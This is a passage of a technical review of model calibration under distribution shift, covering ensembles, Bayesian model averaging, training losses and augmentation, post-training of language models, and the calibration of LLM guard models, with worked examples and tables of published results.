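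Their remedy is to train on a reweighted batch in which an example with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(ηL), with η setting the strength. High loss serves as a rough sign of the combinations with wrong scores. A filtered version applies these weights only to examples on which the experts disagree or the mixture does worse than its best expert, and keeps the ordinary loss on all examples. They tested mixtures of four experts on CIFAR-10 images, on toxic comments from CivilComments, and on PACS with one style held out. The ECEs are in percent:

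| Method | CIFAR-10, all | CIFAR-10, ambiguous images | Comments, all | Comments that mention identity groups | PACS sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.4 | 27.6 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 21.7 |
| Ordinary mixture | 5.5 | 28.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 18.3 |
| Experts calibrated one by one | 4.9 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 19.0 |
| Reweighted training | 9.0 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Filtered reweighting | 1.3 | 12.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

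The gains on the harder subsets are large, and accuracy on the comments did not fall. On the images, reweighted training lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 69.2% when art paintings were the held-out style. It also raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 as a whole, probably by making the model underconfident on easy images.

The experiments support routing as a cause of miscalibration less strongly than the theory does. The single network, which has no router, was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary mixture on both CIFAR-10 and the comments, so most of the error there probably has another cause, such as general overconfidence. Wong and colleagues did not apply the reweighting to a single network, which would have shown whether the improvement depends on having experts. They also did not run MCBoost, so the evidence for multicalibration itself under unknown shifts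 still comes mainly from tabular data.

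## Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Multicalibration covers only shifts in groups that its class of functions can describe. Averaging the predictions of several models doesn't require such a class. This assumes that models trained on the same source data agree on inputs like those in the source, because the labels there constrain their predictions, but disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If so, the average is confident on familiar inputs and less confident on unfamiliar ones.

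### When disagreement tracks error

Suppose three networks each assign a 0.95 probability to "dog" for a clear photograph of a dog, so their average is also 0.95. On a foggy photograph, two still give 0.95 but the third gives 0.10, and the average drops to 0.67.

The value of 0.67 is calibrated only if about two thirds of such inputs show dogs, and averaging does not ensure this. If the networks disagree in the same way on sharp images from a new camera, but the majority is nearly always right, 0.67 is much too low. Disagreement can also grow too slowly as inputs move away from the training data. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured each test image's distance from the nearest training image in a learned feature space. Predictions became less certain with distance, but accuracy fell faster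 than confidence, so the ensembles moved towards overconfidence.

The premise fails completely when all the members rely on the same spurious feature. In the earlier digit example, a network that relies on colour gives class 1 a probability of 0.94 on inputs where class 1's true rate in the target is 0.25. Ten of these networks, each started from a different random initialisation, learn the same correlation from the same data, so their average is still 0.94.

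### What the methods average over

Bayesian methods derive a similar average from probability theory. Let θ be the network's weights and D the labelled source data. One starts with a prior p(θ), the plausibility of each setting of the weights before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior,

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

and the prediction for a new input averages over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

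If the true weights were a random draw from the prior, averaging predictions over the posterior would give the correct probability of each label given the data. Under covariate shift, this would also hold for unfamiliar inputs, so the predictions would be calibrated on any target distribution, on average over draws from the prior. The argument depends on the prior, and nobody knows a realistic prior for millions of weights.

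Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network either. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds only the single most probable setting, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. The other methods approximate more of the posterior, which has many separate peaks:

| Method | What it averages over | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One MAP solution from each of several peaks | One full run per member, typically five to ten |
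| Monte Carlo dropout | Versions of one network with random units switched off | One run |
| Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) | A normal distribution around one peak, fitted to weights saved during training | One run, plus storage |
| Variational inference | A simple distribution, often with independent weights, made as close as possible to the posterior | One run with extra parameters |
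| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) | Samples from the posterior itself, exact in the limit of a very long run | Very high |

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape defined by the posterior. It gives the particle a random push, uses gradients to follow its path, and then accepts or rejects its final position. In full-batch HMC, every gradient requires a pass through the entire training set.

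The compute needed at prediction time depends on the number of networks or samples. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for these methods, lists 23 billion operations for one test network, 93 billion for a deep ensemble, 233 billion for Monte Carlo dropout and 372 billion for a variational network. The last three figures are about 4, 10 and 16 times the first, presumably because the methods used that many passes. Dropout takes little compute to train, but it can need more than an ensemble at prediction time.

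Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Deep ensembles had the best overall results on images in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls them the de facto gold standard, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

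### When a more faithful average does worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that a better approximation of the posterior, obtained with HMC, can give worse predictions under shift. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an HMC average of 20-layer residual networks was over 5 points more accurate than the MAP solution. On heavily pixelated images, the HMC average was 44% accurate and the MAP solution 69%. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, one version of HMC did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

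They explain this using the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black in every training image. The weight on such a pixel always multiplies zero during training, so it has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. HMC therefore gives the weight a random value in each sample, whereas MAP training sets it to zero, where the prior is highest. When fog brightens the corner, the random weight in each sampled network adds a random amount to the signal, while the zero weight in the MAP network adds nothing.

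The same thing happens with any linear dependence in the inputs. Suppose every training input satisfies c · x = c₀ for some fixed vector c. If one adds tc to the weights of a first-layer unit and subtracts tc₀ from its offset, the unit's input changes by

t(c · x − c₀),

which is zero on all the training data. The data therefore contain no information about t. On a target input where c · x − c₀ = δ, the unit's input changes by tδ. Random noise tends to break such dependences and rotating or moving an image tends to preserve them, which fits the results, since HMC was most competitive on rotated, moved, scaled and sheared digits. In convolutional networks, the dependences that matter are those within small patches of the image.

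The random contributions would average to zero in a linear network, but most networks pass each unit's input through a nonlinear function such as max(0, z). If w follows a standard normal distribution and the corner has brightness u, max(0, wu) averages about 0.40u, so a brighter corner systematically changes the input to later layers.

These results are for accuracy. Calibration could behave differently because random weights also make the samples disagree. Take a two-class model whose logit is 3 + wu. The MAP solution has w = 0 and a confidence of 0.95. If u = 4, averaging over a standard normal w lowers that confidence to about 0.75. This drop is expected under the premise, but if the corner is unrelated to the label and the model is still right 95% of the time, the drop leaves the model 20 points underconfident.

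The problem therefore lies in the prior. Giving every pixel's weight the same independent prior amounts to assuming that a bright corner is as likely to matter as a bright centre. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer with covariance

αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the source inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance σ², the weights have prior variance ασ² + ε, so they stay close to zero wherever the source inputs never vary. This prior made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, especially on new datasets such as house numbers. It didn't remove every failure, and HMC still did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Two other remedies, heavier-tailed priors and a posterior sharpened around its peaks, did not solve the problem.

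The new prior assumes that directions in which the source never varies are irrelevant in the target. If a new kind of scanner noise makes diagnosis harder, a model that ignores the noise will stay as confident as before.

Deep ensembles largely avoid the failure because every member is a MAP solution. SWAG and dropout also stay close to MAP training. They are robust here partly because they approximate the posterior poorly in directions that the data do not constrain.

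### Evidence from realistic shifts

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared these approximations on shifts that occur in practice, using WILDS. They also built ensembles of the Bayesian methods, such as several SWAG models trained separately. To distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, they used a signed version of ECE that leaves out the absolute values:

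signed ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · (accₘ − confₘ).

The bins cancel in this sum, so it equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. A positive value means underconfidence. The measure can miss errors that offset each other, but its absolute value was usually very close to the ordinary ECE because most models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

| Task and shift | Classes | Network | Effect of ensembling on calibration |
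|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs, new camera sites | 182 | ResNet-50 | Better |
| Satellite images, different years | 62 | DenseNet-121 | Better |
| Cell images, new experimental batches | 1,139 | ResNet-50 | Better |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 2 | DistilBERT | Almost none |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 5 | DistilBERT | Almost none, with one exception |

On the three image tasks, every ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than any method based on a single peak of the posterior, even though the ensemble members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layers. Using SWAG or dropout models as members instead of ordinary networks brought only a small further gain.

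Seligmann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ensembling mainly makes models less confident and does not automatically calibrate them. On the animal photographs, the best-calibrated single-peak method was a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the loss to fit a normal distribution around the MAP solution. Combining these models produced the most underconfident ensemble.

On the two text tasks, which used the small pretrained language model DistilBERT, ensembles were no more accurate than their members. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is largely responsible, because all the members start with similar weights and converge to the same posterior mode. Too little training is an unlikely cause, since the networks for toxic comments had 84,000 updates, compared with 97,000 for those trained on animal photographs. Variational inference on the last layer was the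 most accurate method on both text tasks, but on the reviews it was much more overconfident than ordinary training. SWAG was the least confident method on both, which made it underconfident on the reviews. No single Bayesian method was reliably calibrated across the tasks.

They also found that dropout and SWAG matched HMC's predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 images more closely than deep ensembles did. This is a weak argument for using dropout or SWAG under shift, because Izmailov and colleagues showed that HMC itself did poorly on many corruptions. The HMC samples may also not represent the true posterior well, since separate runs give different predictions.

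More recently, Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 and found that ensembles of three were better calibrated under natural shifts than single classifiers. The pretrained models differed in training data and methods, so the ensemble members probably had more varied features than copies of one DistilBERT. The comparison suggests that the pretrained starting points matter, but it doesn't isolate their effect because the tasks and networks also differ.

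Low-rank adaptation raises the same concern for large language models. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small additions to them, so an ensemble needs much less compute and storage, but its members share nearly all their weights. They may still disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and a user can measure how often they do without labels.

### Why calibrated members give an underconfident average

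If averaging lowers confidence, it should improve calibration when the members are overconfident and worsen it when they are already calibrated. Wu and Gales (2021) give a short proof for the calibrated case in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* Each member assigns its own predicted class at least as much probability as it assigns the ensemble's, so the ensemble's average confidence is no higher than that of its members. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident. Higher accuracy is the usual reason for building an ensemble.

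Their results on CIFAR-100 show both effects. Each ensemble averages ten networks of one design, and all the numbers are percentages:

| Network | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble with a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1 | 49.2 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
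| Wide ResNet-28 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The LeNets were nearly calibrated on their own, and averaging quadrupled their ECE. The DenseNets were overconfident, and averaging removed most of the error.

Rahaman and Thiery derive the size of the effect for two classes. Let p be the predicted probability of class 1 and let Y be 1 or 0. They define a score,

DC(p) = E[(Y − p)² − p(1 − p)] = E[(Y − p)(1 − 2p)],

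which is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Because the score is quadratic in p, the average p̄ of K models satisfies

DC(p̄) = (1/K) Σᵢ DC(pᵢ) − (1/K²) Σᵢⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

The last term measures disagreement between members. If every member is calibrated, the first term is zero, so the average is underconfident unless the members are identical. The effect also occurs outside deep ensembles. Rahaman and Thiery trained dropout networks on CIFAR-100 with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and often makes networks underconfident. Averaging 20 of them raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%.

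They therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the result. With small training sets, this could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble. Like Wu and Gales, they tested it on data from the same distribution as the calibration set.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

Averaging calibrated models can make the ensemble underconfident, which can be useful under shift. Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features, each of which points to the right class 80% of the time, with independent errors. One model uses the first feature and the other uses the second, both with a confidence of 0.8, so both are calibrated. They agree on 68% of inputs, where their average confidence is 0.8 but their accuracy is 0.64/0.68 = 94%. On the remaining inputs, the average is 0.5, which is correct. A temperature of 0.5 fitted after averaging turns odds of 4 to 1 into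 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and removes the underconfidence.

If each feature is right only 65% of the time in the target, still with independent errors, the models agree on 54.5% of inputs and are right on 78% of those.

| Method | Source ECE | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One calibrated model | 0 | 0.15 |
| Calibrate each model, then average | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average, then calibrate | 0 | 0.09 |

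Calibrating last works best on the source because it removes all the underconfidence. Calibrating first leaves some, which offsets the overconfidence that the shift causes. Roschewitz and colleagues measured the same trade-off on natural shifts. The near-perfect target result in this example is a coincidence, since a milder shift would leave the average underconfident and a stronger one would make it overconfident. The advantage of calibrating first also depends on the models making independent errors. If both models used the same feature, the target ECE would be 0.15 in either order.

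Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, also recommend calibrating models before combining them, but for a different reason. They combine a standard model with a robust one, which relies less on spurious features and is usually less accurate on source data but more accurate on target data. They scale each model so that its average confidence on source data equals its accuracy there, then average the two models' probabilities.

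Calibration matters here because an overconfident model can dominate the average even when another model is better. Suppose the standard model gives class A a probability of 0.99, when 0.70 would be right, and the robust model gives class B 0.80. The plain average favours A, with (0.99 + 0.20)/2 ≈ 0.60. After calibration, the average for A falls to 0.45 and the ensemble predicts B. Members that differ only in their random starting points tend to be overconfident to a similar degree, so this benefit largely disappears. Kumar and colleagues cite Wu and Gales as finding that calibrating such members doesn't help.

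They prove that adding the two models' logits gives the best possible predictions if the models' outputs are independent given the label, the classes are balanced and both models are calibrated. In the two-feature example, adding logits gives the correct source value of 0.94, but it would be as overconfident on the target as calibrating last. In their experiments, averaging probabilities was somewhat more reliable under shift than adding logits.

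On 11 natural shifts, the calibrated ensemble had an average target accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 72.3% for the robust model and 65.2% for the standard one. It was also the most accurate of the three on source data. Over these and three further shifts, calibrating the models before combining them raised the ensemble's target accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7%. These accuracy gains don't establish that the ensemble's probabilities were reliable. Its two members were poorly calibrated on the target, with average ECE rising from 1.6% on the source to 11.3% on the target for one and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the other.

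In the three other shifts, a spurious correlation reverses, as when waterbirds are pictured against land backgrounds. The ensemble's accuracy on these shifts was between that of the robust model and that of the standard model, as Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. The standard model is confidently wrong because it relies on the spurious correlation, and averaging passes part of that error on to the ensemble.

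## Training losses, augmentation and pretraining

Training determines how confident a network is before any correction, and an ensemble only averages the confidence of its members. A network trained with the ordinary NLL often learns to classify every training image correctly. After that, scaling up all its logits always lowers the loss, for the same reason that a temperature fitted on examples without errors falls to zero. The network becomes nearly certain on its training images and too confident on new ones. Several changes to the loss counteract this.

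### The confidence each loss prefers

Label smoothing softens the labels. With K classes, it replaces the label vector y with

ỹₖ = (1 − λ)yₖ + λ/K

and minimizes −Σₖ ỹₖ log fₖ. Entropy regularization keeps the labels but rewards spread-out predictions. If f_y is the probability of the true class and H(f) the entropy of the prediction, its loss is

−log f_y − αH(f).

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well:

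−(1 − f_y)^γ log f_y.

Roschewitz and colleagues use λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. For focal loss, they cite a rule that sets γ to 5 when the true class's probability is below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise.

Suppose a two-class network can't tell certain inputs apart, and 90% of them belong to class 1. If the network gives class 1 a probability p, the expected NLL is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9. Label smoothing moves the minimum to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.88. With entropy regularization, setting the derivative to zero gives

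0.9 − p = αp(1 − p) log(p / (1 − p)),

so p is again about 0.88. Focal loss prefers a much lower value:

| Loss | Preferred confidence if class 1 is right 90% of the time | If it is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL | 0.90 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | 0.88 | 0.975 |
| Entropy regularization | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Both together | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.65 | 1 |

With unlimited data, only the ordinary loss would give calibrated probabilities. The others can still help because a network that fits its training set perfectly matches the case in the last column, whatever its accuracy on new images. In that case, label smoothing stops the margin from growing beyond about 3.7, while entropy regularization alone allows about 10. Focal loss sets no limit, but it multiplies the loss of an example with f_y = 0.99 by one millionth, so such examples hardly affect training. The effect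 on new images depends on how far the reduced confidence offsets overfitting, and none of the formulas contains information about a shift.

### Lower confidence that looks like robustness

In the earlier example with a constant margin, a confidence of 0.95 matched accuracy on the source but was 20 points too high on the target, where accuracy fell to 75%. If a new loss lowers every confidence to 0.80 and changes nothing else, the target ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The model looks far more robust, but it is now 15 points underconfident on the source and no better at separating hard inputs from easy ones.

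One can test for this by fitting a temperature to each network on source data before comparing them. In the example, this brings confidence back to 0.95 and target ECE back to 0.20. If a training method keeps its advantage after this step, it has probably done more than lower confidence on all inputs.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report results with and without such a temperature. Their comparison includes two methods that alter the training images. Mixup replaces pairs of examples with

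x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The blended labels teach the network to change its probabilities gradually between examples. AugMix applies random chains of simple image operations and blends the results, but keeps the original label. The networks below are all DenseNet-121, and the numbers are percentages. Camelyon17 is the tumour task with a new hospital as the target.

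| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy | ECE | ECE with a temperature | Camelyon17, accuracy | ECE | ECE with a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 23.5 | 17.2 | 86.8 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Label smoothing | 73.7 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 85.9 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Focal loss | 72.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Mixup | 75.4 | 14.8 | 17.8 | 88.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| AugMix | 82.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 71.0 | 17.0 | 8.2 |

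Label smoothing and mixup looked much better than ordinary training on the corrupted images, but slightly worse after temperature scaling was applied to every network, so most of their advantage came from lower confidence. Focal loss kept a small part of its advantage after scaling. On Camelyon17, mixup and focal loss still did better than ordinary training after temperature scaling, so overall confidence can't explain all of their gain there.

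AugMix shows how much the effect of augmentation depends on the shift. It raised accuracy by 8 points on the corrupted images and had the lowest ECE there, with or without temperature scaling. On images from the new hospital, it lowered accuracy by 16 points and had the highest ECE. Its random image operations resemble digital corruptions more than changes in how a hospital prepares tissue samples.

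### Filtering images while protecting source calibration

Zhang and colleagues' own method, frequency-aware gradient rectification (FGR), rests on the premise that shifts mainly change the fine detail of images. Networks often use such detail as a shortcut, while coarse shapes keep their meaning. Like multi-domain calibration, the method tries to make the network ignore unstable features, but it picks them by their spatial frequency and needs only one training domain. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

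1. Train the network normally for 200 of its 350 passes through the data.
2. In each later pass, pick 5% of the images at random and remove much of their fine detail with the block-wise transform that JPEG compression uses.
3. For each batch, compute the gradient g of the main loss on filtered and unfiltered images together. The main loss is a variant of focal loss.
4. Compute the gradient h of a smooth version of ECE on unfiltered images only.
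5. If g · h is negative, replace g with g − (g · h / ‖h‖²)h. Then update the weights.

Training moves the weights by a small step −εg, which changes the calibration loss by about −εg · h, so the step would make source calibration worse if g · h is negative. The replacement makes this product zero. For example, if g = (1, −3) and h = (1, 1), the product is −2 and the new direction is (2, −2). Zhang and colleagues prove that this is the closest direction to g that does not increase the calibration loss, to a first approximation.

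They also trained ResNet-50 networks with parts of the method removed. The weighted sum adds the two losses together instead of using the constraint. The numbers are ECEs in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2 | 22.6 | 17.1 | 38.3 |
| Filtering only | 11.5 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Constraint only | 2.2 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 27.5 |
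| Weighted sum | 1.7 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| FGR | 0.7 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 10.5 |

Filtering alone improved calibration under shift but made the classifier underconfident on the source data, a common tradeoff. Adding the constraint removed most of the calibration error on the source data and kept nearly all the improvement on corrupted images. Accuracy hardly changed, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the better calibration.

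The guarantee covers only the training images. A network classifies nearly all of those correctly, so the constraint probably works mainly by limiting the drop in confidence that filtering causes. The result also depends on the batch size. In a separate test on corrupted CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 7.8% with batches of 32 to 14.8% with batches of 512.

The gains were smaller on other kinds of shift. On Camelyon17, Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 2.4% in their main comparison and 1.1% in a later one, while the focal variant alone had 2.7%. On Office-Home, with one image style held out, ECE was 36.5% for ordinary training and 20.4% for FGR, but fitting temperatures reduced these to 15.1% and 13.9%. When they fine-tuned a small vision transformer on Camelyon17, FGR lowered the target ECE from 16.3% to 10.1% but lowered accuracy from 82% to 76%.

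### Architecture and pretraining

Later networks did not continue the trend toward overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had found. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly as corruption increased. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on the source data but better calibrated under shift. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. One convolutional network had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. The paper therefore suggested that architecture was a major cause of the differences in calibration.

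It also examined whether calibration or accuracy matters more to a user. One of its networks was 8 percentage points more accurate than another but had an ECE 0.9 points higher. If the user can reject low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty, the more accurate network incurred a lower overall penalty at every penalty ratio tested, for abstention rates up to 70%.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in later models. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with extensive pretraining, was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Most of the calibration error in ConvNeXt and the other two recent models, EVA and BEiT, was underconfidence. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

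This is again an effect of lower confidence. If ConvNeXt was underconfident throughout, its average confidence on ImageNet was about 77%. If its accuracy also fell to 77% on a target dataset while its confidence stayed the same, it would look perfectly calibrated there. A temperature fitted on the source would raise its confidence to about 86%, leaving it 9 points overconfident on that target. Hekler and colleagues observed this kind of harm with EVA, where source-fitted temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption.

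The pattern disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on medical images. On photographs of skin lesions, stronger corruption raised both the error rate and the ECE of every architecture. On all four of their medical datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the reverse of the 2021 ranking on ImageNet. They attribute the earlier robustness to training, especially pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, but they did not vary architecture, data and training methods separately. A model's calibration on shifted web photographs is therefore a poor predictor of its calibration on shifted medical images.

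### Models that take class names as input

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images paired with text and can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. The user supplies the class names, the model computes how similar the image is to each name, and a softmax turns these similarities into probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated on ImageNet given its accuracy.

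That result need not carry over to other lists of classes. Suppose the logit of the best class is 4 higher than that of every alternative. The confidence is then 0.98 with one alternative and 0.52 with 50. One temperature can give calibrated confidences on both lists only if accuracy changes to match, and the softmax doesn't ensure that. Fitting a temperature on ImageNet and evaluating it on corrupted ImageNet doesn't test this, because the list of classes stays the same.

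Fine-tuning usually adds an output layer and trains it, often with the rest of the image network, on labelled source images. The training loss then shapes confidence as in any other classifier, though Roschewitz and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained model improves calibration under natural shifts. Prompt tuning freezes the model and learns only a few vectors that go next to each class name. Labelled images constrain the probabilities for the classes used in tuning, but not for classes that the user adds later. So neither good calibration on the tuning classes nor a temperature fitted on them guarantees good calibration on the added classes.

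### How post-training changes language models

The overconfidence that post-training often causes in language models is easiest to explain when the training reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a set of questions that look alike to the model, and B to the rest. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

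which is highest at p = 1. The model would then be certain and right 70% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers minimizes the NLL instead, which is lowest at p = 0.7.

Experiments on Qwen3 models are consistent with this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. Accuracy improved, but average confidence also increased, and one measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO gained more accuracy but stayed overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, including on data unlike the training data. A second cause, according to the paper, is that a model already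 gives its final answer a probability close to 1 by the time it has written out its reasoning, so GRPO has few cautious answers to reinforce.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to restore well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. On a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning on the original solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The training data covered all seven benchmarks in the evaluation, so this experiment does not test calibration on new tasks.

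The conversation format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies models' overconfidence in their own answers as a basic cause of miscalibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own output than when it is presented as a user's.

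### Safety filters on new and adversarial inputs

Guard models are language models that label a user's prompt, or another model's response, as safe or unsafe. They face constant shift because users keep inventing new ways to evade them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. The ECE of Meta's first Llama Guard ranged from 10.5% on responses by Llama 2 to 49.4% on those by Solar.

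They then fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it everywhere. Their published averages for prompts include XSTest itself. Separating it from the other six prompt benchmarks shows how little carried over (ECE in percent):

| Guard model | XSTest, before | XSTest, after | Other six, before | Other six, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 20.5 | 9.4 | 29.8 | 29.1 |
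| Llama-Guard2 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 13.9 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 23.5 | 18.7 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 18.6 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| WildGuard | 5.0 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 15.6 |

Every guard improved on XSTest, but on the other benchmarks, three improved by less than a point and three got worse. The temperature transferred better to responses, where it lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards, usually by 1 to 4 points.

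Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It divides each class's probability by the probability that the guard gives that class on a blank input. WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction raises a predicted 5% chance that a prompt is unsafe to 91%. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.1% on a benchmark of harmful requests but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data. A blank prompt is safe, so the guard's confidence about it is weak evidence of bias.

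Adversarial prompts, which are written to get past safety training, show most clearly that a classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated. On these prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of unsafe prompts it caught. If both scores cover the same prompts, most of the calibration error must come from underconfidence, although Liu and colleagues describe guard models as generally overconfident. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 points, and a higher temperature would make it worse.

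More recent guards show the same separation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers on held-out benchmarks, but their confidence was less reliable. Its own model, LLaDA-Guard, scores a text under each class instead of predicting the label directly, and had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On unseen datasets, these models were still good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones, but the best ECE was 20.6%. An operator could use such scores to choose which verdicts a person should review first, but not to estimate how many verdicts are wrong.

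## What comparative tests on unseen shifts show

Much of the evidence so far comes from researchers who test their own new method on shifts they chose. Fair comparisons by researchers who aren't promoting one of the methods are a better guide to how each would do on a new shift.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparative tests must not use target labels to choose a method's settings, because a real user would not have them. Even a small leak can change a result. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of 0.25 between accuracy gaps and failed corrections, but it would have been 0.44 if they had measured both with the same labels.

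The calibration data must not imitate the test shift either. A temperature fitted on noisy images should do well on other noisy images, but that is weak evidence that it will do well on images from a new scanner.

A test also needs a proper score, because an uninformative model can have a low ECE. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) trained simple classifiers of tissue images on the features of eight pretrained models. On a seven-class breast tissue task with 1% of the training labels, the classifier built on CLIP had the lowest ECE of the eight after temperature scaling, but it assigned 92% of the test images to one class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparing corrections by how much they improve a proper score, which penalizes a correction that discards useful information. Each of its nearly 2,000 experiments fits and tests the correction on the same dataset, so the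 benchmark provides no evidence about shift.

Proper scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so post-hoc corrections should be compared on the same network, and training methods should be compared only after each network has its own temperature fitted on source data. Zhang and colleagues' frequency-aware training lost its large advantage on CIFAR-100 source images once temperatures were fitted this way. A ResNet-50 trained with it then had an ECE of 2.5%, compared with 2.3% after ordinary training.

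An oracle temperature is a useful reference. If a method leaves an ECE of 10% and the oracle leaves 9%, a better temperature would hardly help. If the oracle leaves 1%, almost all the error comes from choosing the wrong temperature.
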